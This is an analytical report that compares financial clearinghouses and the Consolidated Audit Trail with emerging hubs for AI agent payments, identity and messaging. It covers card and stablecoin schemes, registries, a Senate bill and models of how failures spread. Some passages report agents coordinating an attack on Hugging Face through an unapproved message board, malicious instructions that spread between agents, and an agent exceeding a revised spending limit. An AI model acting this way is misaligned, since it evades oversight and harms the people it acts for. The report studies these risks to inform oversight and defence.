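On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as now, but directly to the SEC or an operator it chose. The exchanges would no longer govern the system, and Congress would fund it through the SEC's budget. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), and the SEC has not said when it will decide.

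Randall puts the intended savings at more than $100 million a year. The SEC would have a stronger reason to drop expensive features if it had to justify their cost to Congress. But the industry would probably still pay, because the law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges. In practice, the exchanges pass these fees on to brokers, who pass them on to customers.

The exchanges also want to keep their access to the data, which they use to police their own markets. Legis1 reports that Nasdaq and Cboe asked for all exchanges to have equal access. If the SEC restricted access, an exchange might again see little more than the trading on its own platform.

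The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time. Two firms' clocks could then differ by as much as 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast trader to place and cancel many orders. If the reports of two events don't belong to the same chain, their time stamps may not show which event came first.

### What each record can show, and to whom

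Within its own market, the audit trail achieved much more than the repositories did, mainly because one regulator, the SEC, had authority over every exchange and broker. The SEC could impose a common format and deadline, while the FSB could only make recommendations to governments.

| | Trade repositories | Consolidated Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Privately traded derivatives worldwide, but in many databases | US shares and listed options in one database, including cancelled orders |
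| Delay | Reports often due the next working day, but no routine global combination | Raw data after two days, linked data after six |
| Cost | No common budget, and fees at each repository | About $156 million in 2026, plus firms' own reporting costs |
| Who may look | Each regulator, within its legal powers | The SEC and regulatory staff at the exchanges and FINRA |

Neither record lets a bank or clearinghouse see its customers' positions elsewhere. CAT rules forbid commercial use of other firms' data, and brokers cannot look up their customers' codes. The Financial Information Forum criticised a rule that makes brokers watch for unusually large traders, because a broker does not know what a customer does at other brokers. It suggested that the SEC use the CAT to find these traders instead.

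This secrecy is reasonable, since a firm that could see its rivals' positions might trade against them. But it leaves a supervisor to notice a dangerous position and act on it. A compromise would be to give each hub a participant's total position without showing where the rest of it is held. That would help clearinghouses make the correction for split positions that Glasserman and colleagues describe.

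Offsetting positions are harder to deal with. Even if Hub 1 could see in a shared record that Hub 3 owed A 100, that money would go to A's estate if A failed, and Hub 1 would have to claim alongside A's other creditors. Hub 1 could safely ask A for less margin only if it had a legal right to the money, like the one that FICC and CME give each other.

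## The hubs AI agents use now, and how far they connect

The SEC ordered US exchanges to combine their records, but no regulator has given such an order to the services that AI agents use. As of December 2026, these services carry four kinds of traffic: payments, proofs of identity, messages between agents, and requests to use tools such as calendars or databases.

Many of the services share protocols, which are common rules that let separate systems communicate. Unlike a protocol, a hub has an operator who can record or block traffic. Email runs on shared protocols, so a Gmail user can write to an Outlook user, but no company carries all email or can switch it off. Two hubs can use the same protocol without either operator seeing the other's traffic.

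### Card payments

Denton's proposal to govern agents through payments depends on central companies such as Visa being able to recognise and refuse agents. Visa and Mastercard have both begun to register agents, but separately.

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 with Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Visa vets each agent and gives it a digital key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent signs its requests to a shop's website with this key, and Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how the shop can check the signature. Eco's *Visa Trusted Agent Protocol TAP Explained* says shops check it against a directory run by Visa, and that the protocol itself doesn't move money. A shop could therefore recognise an agent without telling Visa what the agent looked at, though Visa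 would learn more if the agent then paid with a Visa card.

Only agents registered with the company can make payments through Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* reports that the payments use network tokens, codes that stand in for card numbers and show which agent made which purchase. Mastercard can therefore track an agent across shops, as long as the agent keeps paying through Mastercard.

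Each registration seems to count only with the company that issued it, so an agent would need both approvals to use both schemes. If Mastercard removed an agent for fraud, Visa would have to learn of this and decide for itself whether to do the same.

A user's permission may be recognized on more networks than an agent's registration. In September 2025, Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard way to record what a user has allowed an agent to buy and how it may pay. These records, called mandates, are digitally signed so that any later change can be detected. Mastercard and Google then developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving to shops, banks and card networks what the user approved. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, says it is designed to work on other payment networks as well as Mastercard's.

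Google and Mastercard have since given both standards to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the passkeys that replace passwords. A FIDO working group will review and develop them, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. FIDO will look after the standards but does not process payments, so it does not see the mandates that agents use.

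Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, warns that without coordination, protocols will express users' consent in incompatible ways. For example, if a user lets an agent spend up to $100, one protocol might count delivery charges towards the limit while another leaves them out. A company that accepts a permission from another protocol could then approve a purchase the user never intended.

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe run the Agentic Commerce Protocol. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, describes how the protocol lets people buy products inside a ChatGPT conversation. Stripe also offers tokens that let an agent use a payment method the user has approved without seeing the card number. OpenAI can see the conversation that leads to a purchase, and Stripe can see the payments it processes. According to the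 note, the scheme began charging a 4% fee on agent-led purchases in early 2026. The fee gives its operators a commercial reason to keep purchases inside the scheme.

Google's equivalent is the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets people buy from shops inside Google Search and its Gemini assistant. It works with AP2, and UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies where in an order each mandate goes. But a shop that can process Stripe tokens does not automatically accept AP2 mandates, or vice versa. Visa's *From bot to buyer* argues that shops cannot build a custom connection for every AI platform, and that most rival protocols would require them to. Visa is promoting its own protocol, but shops do face this problem.

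### Stablecoin payments

Cards are a poor fit for very small payments because a fixed fee of around 30 cents can exceed the price. Agents mostly make these payments with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The main protocol is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed with Cloudflare. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects, now oversees it.

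Blockchains such as Base and Solana record x402 payments publicly, so outsiders can count them. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the total at about $15 million over 109.6 million payments between May 2025 and 21 April 2026. These figures exclude tests and "wash" activity, in which people trade with themselves to make a service look busy. The average is about 14 cents per payment, although the article calls it a fraction of a cent.

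Harvey's report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, *Who Pays the Agent?*, gives a much larger total of $73 million over 176 million payments. Visa notes that the unadjusted totals are higher than its own, which probably explains part of the gap. Both totals are tiny compared with the amounts card networks handle.

Harvey also finds that 98.6% of these payments used a single stablecoin, USDC, and warns that they all depend on the reserves, technology and legal standing of its issuer, Circle. This makes Circle a hub of sorts, because it can freeze USDC held at a particular address on any of the main x402 blockchains. But an address does not show which agent uses it or who owns that agent, and the owner can open a new address.

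A newer rival, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026. It can use cards as well as stablecoins. The public dataset described in Dune's *Agentic payments* counts only the payments that the protocol settles on Tempo's blockchain.

Some companies take part in several schemes and may see more than the operator of any one of them. Stripe helped create the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Machine Payments Protocol, and it was a launch partner for Visa's protocol. Coinbase developed x402, became a partner in AP2, and was also a launch partner for Visa's protocol. Harvey divides agent payments into six layers, such as wallets and settlement, and finds that Coinbase and Stripe each operate in five. Either company could in principle match records across unconnected schemes, but only for the payments it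 handles itself.

### One purchase through two schemes

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a good rucksack for less than $100. The agent pays a review site five cents for its test results, then buys a $90 rucksack from a shop.

The agent makes the first payment through x402. When it requests the test results, the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in USDC and repeats the request. The site checks the payment, often through a service called a facilitator, and sends the results.

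The agent buys the rucksack by card, using AP2:

1. The shop signs a statement of the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares a checkout mandate, which covers what to buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how to pay. A screen that the AI does not control shows them to the user, who signs.
3. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that holds the user's card details, and to the card network. They check it, and the agent gets a payment credential.
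4. The agent gives the shop the credential and the checkout mandate. The shop makes sure the order matches what it signed, and its payment processor collects the money.
5. The shop and the processor issue receipts, which either side can use in a dispute.

These steps follow Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* and AP2's *Implementation Considerations*. If the user is away, the agent can complete the purchase within limits the user signed beforehand.

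AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires each payment mandate to include a hash, a short code computed from the order. The hash ties the payment to one order without listing its contents. If the user later complains of receiving the wrong item, the shop can produce the order and the other parties can check that it matches the hash.

The record of the whole purchase ends up in several places:

| Who | The $90 card payment | The five-cent payment |
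|---|---|---|
| Company running the agent | The user's request, the order and both mandates | The request and the payment |
| Shop | The order and the payment credential | Nothing |
| Holder of the card details, card network and payment processor | The amount, the card and the hash | Nothing |
| Review site | Nothing | The request and the paying address |
| Public blockchain | Nothing | Both addresses, the amount and the time |

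Only the agent's operator can see that the two payments belong to the same task, because neither payment refers to the other. If the first agent had hired another company's agent to read the reviews, even the first agent's operator might not have known about the five-cent payment.

On the card side, Verifiable Intent deliberately gives each party only the information it needs. No single participant sees the full record, according to an article on the FIDO Alliance's site. This protects the user's privacy, but anyone investigating a harmful agent would have to collect parts of the record from several companies.

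The pieces may be less scattered in practice than they appear in the table, because AP2 defines five roles but lets one company fill several of them. A company that supplied the agent, the approval screen and the wallet would hold most of the card record.

### Messages and tools

Most discussion of the other traffic is about two open protocols. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Google created Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies exchange messages and divide tasks. Both now belong to projects under the Linux Foundation.

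Neither protocol has a central operator that watches the traffic. If an agent uses MCP to read a calendar at one company and search for flights at another, each company sees only the requests it receives. Anthropic sees neither set of requests unless the agent runs on one of its models. A business can create a local hub by sending all its agents' requests through one gateway, but the gateway will not show what other businesses' agents are doing.

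A2A can carry payment arrangements as well as messages. An agent that uses it publishes a description of itself called an Agent Card. AP2's *A2A Extension* requires agents that support AP2 to state their role in a purchase, such as shopper or merchant, in the card. This helps agents find each other, but the card is self-reported, so anyone dealing with an agent still needs a way to verify who is behind it.

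Chains of agents make the record harder to assemble. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, describes an agent that buys market data from a second agent, has a third analyse a transaction and stores the audit trail with a fourth service. Anyone checking afterwards has to establish whether every important step stayed within the owner's instructions, even though a different operator may run each step. Gong concludes that agent protocols do not yet form a coherent financial architecture.

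Agents can also communicate outside these protocols. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the evaluation group METR investigated the 2026 attack on Hugging Face and found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unapproved message board. The board was in effect an unsupervised hub, where the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack. About 700 of the agents carried it out.

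Whether an organisation can block anything is a good test of whether it runs a hub or only looks after a protocol:

| Service | Who runs it | What they could block |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Recognition of an agent at shops that use Visa's directory |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | An agent's payments through the scheme |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Purchases in ChatGPT and payments through Stripe |
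| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | FIDO Alliance, as standards | Nothing directly |
| x402 | Linux Foundation, as a standard | Nothing directly, though Circle can freeze USDC |
| MCP and A2A | Linux Foundation projects, as standards | Nothing directly |

### Registries and traceable identifiers

Harvey counts more than 104,000 registered agents across at least 15 directories and registries. The true number may be lower, because the same agent can appear in more than one.

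Some registries would sit on a public blockchain. One proposed standard, ERC-8004, would let anyone look up an agent's identity and reputation there. The entries would be easy to share, but an entry helps enforcement only if it leads to a person or company that a court can reach.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) report a design for tracing AI agents to their owners, from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and regulators. An agent's owner would register it with an independent registry, which would issue an identifier that works like a number plate. A shop could see that the agent had an identifier without learning who owned the agent. If the agent caused harm, the shop could ask the registry to trace the owner. The most sensitive information could stay with a neutral third party that would release it only through a legal process.

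The registry could also hold a profile of the agent, including the AI model it uses and what its owner has authorised it to do. Businesses would decide how much to check. One selling a five-cent report online might not check identity at all, while a bank might require the owner's identity before opening an account.

AI agents are harder to register than people or cars because someone can copy an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues therefore want identifiers to track an agent's ancestry and permissions, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

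The design protects privacy but limits how well hubs could combine their records. The identifiers are "pairwise", which in digital identity systems normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. Two shops or two payment companies therefore could not find a shared customer by comparing lists; only the registry could make the match. A company's Legal Entity Identifier, by contrast, lets anyone with access to two financial databases match that company's entries.

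Having several registries would cause a further problem. If an owner registered one agent with each of ten registries, no registry would have a record of the other nine agents. The registries would need a common way to identify the owner and permission to exchange that information. The workshop participants thought their design could start with existing standards and without new laws, but voluntary registration would probably miss the people with the most to hide.

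Strict checks could also send agents elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrencies. They suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse to use cryptocurrencies without explicit human instructions. This safeguard would apply whichever hub an agent used, but it would not cover agents whose developers left out the training.

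### The IMF note

Davidovic and Tourpe's April 2026 note gives their own views, not necessarily those of the IMF. They aim to frame the problem without prescribing policy.

Davidovic and Tourpe divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the first, the agent works out what to do, for example by comparing the prices of a book. The second checks whether the agent has permission and whether the payment complies with fraud and sanctions rules. The third moves the money. AI models can give different answers to the same request, so Davidovic and Tourpe want to confine their judgement to the first layer and have the other two follow fixed rules.

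The second layer is the natural place to stop a harmful agent, but the schemes overlap there. Visa's directory, Mastercard's registration, AP2's mandates and the spending limits in crypto wallets each perform some of that layer's functions.

The note also points out that most payment laws require a payment to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder. A person who tells an agent to buy a book whenever the price falls has given a general permission and may never see the individual payment. The bank needs a record that connects the permission to the payment, and AP2's mandates are one attempt to provide it. But if the agent pays through a scheme that cannot read the mandate, the bank loses that connection.

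Davidovic and Tourpe also worry about many agents behaving alike. If agents with similar models all move money at once, they could strain the banks and payment systems that settle the transfers, while each provider might notice only a brief rise in activity. The note recommends that policymakers monitor agents' behaviour and payments in real time, and that regulators consider requiring financial agents to have verified identities linked to legal entities. It also cites advice that payment networks build global agent registries and open protocols that work across AI platforms.

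In their note, Davidovic and Tourpe prefer to stop agents with several switches at different points in the payment system rather than a single central one. They also want clear rules on who may use the switches, and milder steps available before a full shutdown. A single switch could fail, or an attacker could use it to shut down legitimate payments. Emergency stops already exist in automated trading, but they usually rely on regulated firms and centralised control, and agents that work across several platforms weaken both conditions.

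This avoids dependence on one operator, but it makes communication between operators more important. If a wallet provider stops an agent, the card networks and stablecoin services need to hear about it quickly and recognise the same agent or owner in their own records. That is difficult while each scheme registers agents in its own way.

### The AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create one registration that many large platforms would have to recognise. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (US Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

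It was still pending there when Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), a discussion draft released that June, would apply to consumer services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, including social networks, online shops, personal finance services and AI services. Users could appoint an agent from any registered provider, and the service would have to let the agent do what the user could do there, on the same terms. A service that gave its own agent a convenient connection would have to offer competitors an equivalent one.

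Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write common standards for proving an agent's identity, limiting its permissions and withdrawing them immediately. An agent could then use the same proof of registration at every covered platform, which the card networks' separate schemes do not offer.

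A platform could set reasonable security standards and turn away a registered agent that failed them, but it would have to report its reasons to the FTC. The agent's provider would get a chance to fix the problem and could appeal. Other platforms could still let the agent in.

The FTC would have the broader power to end the right of a provider's agents to access all the covered platforms at once, by removing the provider from the register for breaking the rules. This shared way to stop agents would require a legal procedure, so it would probably be too slow for an attack in progress. It also would not cover smaller services or prevent agents from paying each other in stablecoins.

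The draft would do less to make agents' activity visible. Each agent would have to keep real-time records of what it did, but the draft doesn't require it to show them to anyone except the user, who could also have them deleted. The FTC would know which providers had registered and which agents had been refused by platforms, but it would not routinely receive records of what the agents did. An agent would also need the user's specific permission to hand its authority to another company's agent. This would make chains of agents easier to trace if each agent kept its records.

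The bill's interoperability duties apply between agents and platforms, so they would let one agent use a shop, a social network and a finance app, but would not require those services to share information about it with each other. It is also unclear whether they would cover a card network, which deals mainly with banks and shops. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner makes a first foray into agentic AI regulation* pointed out that the privacy and security protections needed for such access were not yet in place.

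Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill leaves open who pays when an agent with valid credentials does something the user never authorised. The user, shop, platform and agent provider could each blame another, and each would have only its own part of the record as evidence.

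## What carries over from clearinghouses to agent hubs

Agents' dealings now pass through several services that have little information about each other's traffic, as derivatives trades did with clearinghouses after 2008. The research results from finance apply to these services only if the conditions that caused them also exist among agents.

No study appears to have modelled rival agent hubs directly. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) comes closest, but it mainly models competition for traffic among agents, such as search tools and answer generators, rather than among hub operators. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a platform on which customers' agents negotiate with businesses' agents. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, links concentrated infrastructure and supervisors' visibility to systemic risk, but has not tested the full model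 against data.

But rival hubs already exist. An updated appendix to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) names several sites that advertised work for agents in early 2026, including ClawGig, Dotblack and WORQ. Some hold payments until the work is done or let agents subcontract to each other.

Without direct studies, the best available test is to ask what produced each financial result and whether agent hubs have it too.

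| Case | What produced the result | Is it present among agent hubs? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default swaps | Dealers owed each other large sums that could offset | Rarely, because many agent payments settle at once |
| Dollar interest-rate swaps | Dealers posted margin on opposite positions at two clearinghouses | Only if agents' work starts to need long-lasting collateral |
| Archegos | A client spread its positions over banks that could not see the total | Yes, an agent can use several payment schemes |
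| European links | A clearinghouse still had to pay its members if a linked one failed | Not yet, but hubs could come to rely on each other's approvals |
| Treasury clearing | A mandate pushed many firms into clearing at about the same time | No, nobody has to use an agent hub |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | One regulator had authority over every exchange and broker | No |

### Only debts offset

Most of what passes between agents is not a debt, so it cannot be netted. If one agent asks another for a weather forecast and the second asks the first to book a table, the two requests don't cancel. Neither do permissions to read two different people's calendars. Delegated tasks do create obligations, but the two sides can offset a translation against a tax return only if they agree on what each is worth.

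In Gong's similar definition, an agent takes part in agent-to-agent finance by creating or discharging obligations. A customer-service bot that can do neither therefore falls outside the core of the field, however autonomous it is.

Payments often create no debts to net either. An agent that buys data through x402 pays before it receives the data, so it never owes the seller money. Splitting such payments between hubs creates no new exposure.

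Agents could delay payments to net them, but this would create the exposure that immediate payment avoids. Suppose an agent makes 100 purchases of five cents from the same seller, and each payment carries a 30-cent fee. Paying separately costs $30 in fees, while a single $5 payment costs 30 cents, but the seller then has to trust the buyer for up to $5. That may be worthwhile if the buyer is a known company, but not if it is an anonymous agent.

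Immediate payment also requires money in advance. An agent that uses four payment schemes may need a reserve at each for unexpected payments. If these needs vary independently and by the same amount, Duffie and Zhu's √C result applies, so four separate reserves must be twice as large in total as a shared one. The cost is small for now, because stablecoin payments by agents are tiny and agents can often move money between schemes.

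If agents do start to owe each other money, they may be able to net those debts without a hub that takes on their risk. *TradeMech* (2026) describes a method for markets in one or two interchangeable goods. It rearranges contracts into chains and loops and removes as many unnecessary transfers as possible. If a participant fails to commit what it has to send, the method removes that trade, restores it as a contract between the original two parties, and nets the rest again, so nobody becomes exposed to a new counterparty.

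In principle, rival hubs could use a method like this to cancel the circle of three debts without guaranteeing each other's payments. Somebody would still need to see all three debts, so the hubs would have to share information.

### Where lasting exposures could arise

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding, releasing and refunding money when agents do paid work. Some of the researchers work for companies that build agent-payment services. The standard separates jobs that put only a fee at risk from jobs that put the customer's other money at risk.

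If a customer orders a slide deck, only the fee is at risk. The customer pays it to a third-party escrow service, which holds the money while an evaluator checks the slides against the agreement. The service then pays the agent's provider or refunds the customer. x402 can carry the payments but does not provide escrow.

Escrow is not enough if the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the work. Hua and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

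1. The customer puts a $2 service fee into escrow.
2. An underwriter, which works like an insurer, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents. It also asks the agent's provider for $1 of collateral.
3. The customer pays the premium, the provider posts the collateral, and the agent receives the $10.
4. If the exchange succeeds, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If the agent loses the money in a way the policy covers, the customer can claim compensation.

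If the underwriter has to repay the full $10, it can take $1 from the collateral and keep the premium, so it loses $8.80. The premium covers its expected losses only if the chance of having to repay the full $10 is below about 2.2%.

The underwriter is exposed from the moment the agent receives the money until the deadline for claims. Exposure would last longer for an agent that manages investments than for one that changes $10. It could also last longer if the parties can appeal. In the clearinghouse that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, for example, a payment decision stays provisional until any appeal period ends.

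Even these exposures differ from swaps. If one agent changes US dollars into Canadian dollars and another does the reverse, both can lose their customers' money, so covering both jobs doesn't cancel the risk. An underwriter relies instead on having many customers, few of whom should lose money at the same time. If rival underwriters split the customers, each has a smaller pool and less predictable losses.

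A larger pool does not help if a fault strikes every agent at once. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work for the Federal Reserve but give only their own views, prove this for agents that share an AI model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Suppose a flaw in the shared model has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 100 on every job. The loss per job averages 1 across all years but 20 across the worst 5% of them, however many jobs there are. Neither one hub nor several can diversify this risk away if all the agents use the same model.

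Unless rival hubs shared their records, an underwriter could also promise the same reserves to customers at several of them, like the insurer in Acharya and Bisin's model.

### Competition over standards

Hua and colleagues tested their standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs, with an average failure rate of 15%. An underwriter that knew the true risks and charged no markup on its premiums sold cover on 45% of jobs. It reduced customers' average losses by 61% but became insolvent. With a 10% markup, it stayed solvent.

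When the underwriter mistook every risky job for a safe one, it charged nothing, sold cover on 82% of jobs and lost almost 48 times as much as the accurate underwriter did without a markup. The simulation included only one underwriter and used invented failure rates. If several underwriters competed, customers would probably favour whichever charged least, even if it charged less because it underestimated the risk. Glasserman and colleagues found a similar danger when two clearinghouses disagree about the cost of selling a position.

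Clearing members share each other's losses, so they have a reason to object to lax standards. A hub that only checks identities has no such members, and much of the harm from a bad approval would fall on others, so it might relax its checks further than LCH or CME relaxed margin requirements. Making hubs pay for some of the harm caused by agents they approve could discourage some of this loosening, at least where the harm can be valued in money.

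Voluntary restraint may not last. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, discusses agents that draw on a shared resource, such as a reservoir or the capacity of a power line. The report argues that limits on use have to come from rules that bind everyone, because an organisation that limits its own agents soon loses out to others that don't. The same reasoning applies to identity checks if customers prefer the hub with the fewest checks.

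### How much of a chain one hub can see

Suppose one agent hires a second, which hires a third, and so on, until the chain contains L dealings. Let s_h be hub h's share of all dealings. If each dealing goes to a hub at random, independently of the others, hub h handles the whole chain with probability s_h^L. The chance that any one hub handles the whole chain is

Σ s_h^L,

where Σ means adding up the result for every hub.

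If each dealing is routed independently among three equal hubs, the chance that a single hub handles all four dealings in a chain is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or 3.7%. If one hub has 80% of the traffic and the other two have 10% each, the chance is about 41%. With ten dealings, it falls to 11%, so even a dominant hub handles only part of most long chains.

These figures illustrate the effect of splitting traffic and do not come from data on real agents. Related dealings may well stay together, for example because a company uses the same service for all its agents. Suppose that after each dealing there is a 50% chance that the next one automatically stays at the same hub, and that otherwise it goes to a hub at random. If q is the chance of staying, the formula becomes

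Σ s_h × (q + (1−q)s_h)^(L−1).

The chance that one hub sees four dealings then rises to 30% with equal hubs and 62% with a dominant one. But somebody with something to hide could reduce that chance to zero by using a different hub for each step. Ordinary purchases that use two payment schemes, like the rucksack buyer's, can have the same effect.

Links improve visibility more than one might expect. Suppose each agent belongs to one hub, chosen at random, and each hub sees every dealing involving its agents. In a chain of four dealings among five agents, a hub with only the second and fourth agents as members still sees all four dealings, because each involves one of those two agents.

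| Arrangement, with four dealings | Three equal hubs | Shares of 80%, 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected hubs, independent dealings | 3.7% | 41% |
| Unconnected hubs, related dealings often stay together | 30% | 62% |
| Linked hubs, one membership per agent | 51% | 88% |

However, the hub also has to detect that the third agent in the chain, which belongs to another hub, is the same agent in both dealings. If that agent shows each party a different identifier, as in the privacy-protecting design reported by Hadfield and colleagues, the hub may treat the two dealings as unrelated.

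Rivals could instead combine their records. Reid and colleagues say this would require a common way to identify agents and a shared log in which nobody could secretly change an entry. Each organisation would also sign the record of what its own agents did. A signature stops the organisation from later denying that it vouched for the record, but does not prove that the record is true.

Even a complete list of agents may not show who controls them. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who could find only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One person might run a whole chain of agents that appear independent at the hub.

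### What a link between agent hubs could pass on

A link between clearinghouses passes on debts, whereas a link between agent hubs would mainly let one hub accept agents because another had checked them.

That trust could be misplaced if the agent's identity or reputation is false. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers under many names and uses some of them to praise another. A hub that imports this reputation would treat the agent as having many satisfied customers. They suggest tying every agent to a verified owner, so that hubs can ignore praise from agents with the same owner.

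Approvals can also be wrong or out of date. In another example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets an agent spend $20,000 on computer equipment, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. If the approval had also passed to a second hub, the correction would have had to reach that hub too.

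Judgements about completed work pose a similar problem. In de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan's proposal, each agreement sets the minimum quality of evidence for deciding whether an agent did its job. A linked hub that relies on the decision might require stronger evidence.

An agent that an attacker has taken over may be the most dangerous thing to cross a link. An attacker can hide malicious instructions in ordinary text, including an instruction to pass them on to other agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts to plant such instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours.

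Margin is a poor defence against these failures. Clearinghouses can use past price changes to estimate losses, and money can fully compensate members for them. Money can also compensate a shop for a fraudulent order, but it cannot make leaked medical records private again or stop an instruction that agents are still copying. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that harms such as defamation and loss of privacy have no agreed price, so nobody could work out how much margin would be enough.

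Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that harm by AI agents has no equivalent of a bank's capital. In their framework, an organisation decides how much human review an agent needs, which of its actions must be reversible, and what it must never be able to do. They prove that only prevention works against irreversible harm. The proof assumes that a reviewer cannot stop the action in time, and they accept that review can replace some prevention where this assumption is wrong. It might be wrong for a hub that holds risky requests until somebody approves them.

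### When a failure spreads

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) borrows a measure from the study of epidemics. If a compromised agent reaches k others, and each has a probability p of obeying the malicious instruction and passing it on, the expected number of new infections is

R = k × p.

An outbreak tends to die out if R is below 1 and can grow if R is above 1. Suppose a compromised agent reaches 20 others at its hub and p is 4%. Then R is 0.8, and the outbreak affects five agents on average, including the first. If a link lets the compromised agent reach 20 more agents at another hub, R doubles to 1.6, even though no agent has become easier to fool.

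More connections can therefore cancel out better defences. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* points out that making agents ten times harder to infect achieves nothing if each message reaches ten times as many of them. On a forum where every post reaches all the other agents, an outbreak could sustain itself once there were more than ten agents, even if they all ran the most resistant model in the paper's comparison.

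Nagaraj and Lee calculate how far an outbreak can spread in a large random network. They write β for the average number of connections multiplied by the chance of infection along each one. If β is above 1, an outbreak that takes hold reaches a share S of all agents, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

With β at 1.6, S is about 64%. There is also a 36% chance that an outbreak from a single agent fizzles out early.

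If the agents are divided equally among m isolated hubs, and β is the same inside each, an outbreak that starts in one hub can reach at most S/m of all agents, or about 21% with three hubs. If cutting the links also leaves agents with fewer connections, β falls too and the outbreak may never take hold.

But this limit fails if the attacker infects an agent at each of the three hubs, because the total can then return to 64%. Unconnected rivals may also be less isolated than the formula assumes, since an agent that uses all three hubs can carry an infection between them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a shared resource can expose otherwise unconnected agents. For example, agents at rival hubs might all use the same online tool.

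Closing one type of link may not stop an outbreak. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish attacks that exploit a technical connection from those in which one agent persuades another to do something harmful. Under certain conditions, the β values for the two routes can be added. If each is 0.6, neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but their combined value of 1.2 could. If a payment hub cut its links, agents could still spread the harmful instruction through messages.

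A failure can even spread through agents that haven't been compromised. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* describes agents that work correctly but pass on the effects of a false price or news item by reacting to it. Separate hubs offer little protection if their agents all watch the same prices.

### Monitoring across marketplaces

In an example from Reid and colleagues, many shopping agents notice that one energy supplier has cut its price and switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all leave for the next cheapest supplier, which then does the same. Each agent is trying to get its owner a good deal, and none can see the cycle it is helping to create.

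They recommend tracking how agents move between marketplaces and slowing or pausing transactions when too many agents act alike. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction would also give people time to respond. Stock exchanges already use some of these controls, but they have rules about who can pause trading. Reid and colleagues find that no standards body has brought agent platforms together to agree on similar rules, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted everyone's business.

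The thresholds that should trigger a warning are also unknown. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) suggests monitoring agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated their activity is, and how closely their actions match, but it doesn't specify what concentration of transfers would make a chain of failures likely.

Speed is another difficulty. The Consolidated Audit Trail takes days to link its data, but a malicious instruction might spread between agents within hours. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) proposes several layers of oversight that work at machine speed, with AI systems making preliminary judgements about other agents. However, if the overseers use the same model as the agents, a single flaw could affect both.

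### The case for and against four designs

A **single hub** is best placed to recognise an attack spread over many businesses and to follow a whole chain of dealings. Its controls are also the simplest, because it could shut out an agent without asking other operators to do the same. It would have less reason than Credit Suisse did to tolerate a risky customer, because the customer could not move to a rival hub.

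The main objection to a single hub is that it concentrates failure and power. An outage would stop everyone's dealings, and an attacker who took control of the hub could shut down legitimate agents or let harmful ones through. The operator, or a government that controlled it, could watch what everyone bought, raise fees or exclude a competitor. A company cut off by mistake would have no other hub to use while it appealed. Strong courts and regulators could limit abuse but could not prevent a technical failure.

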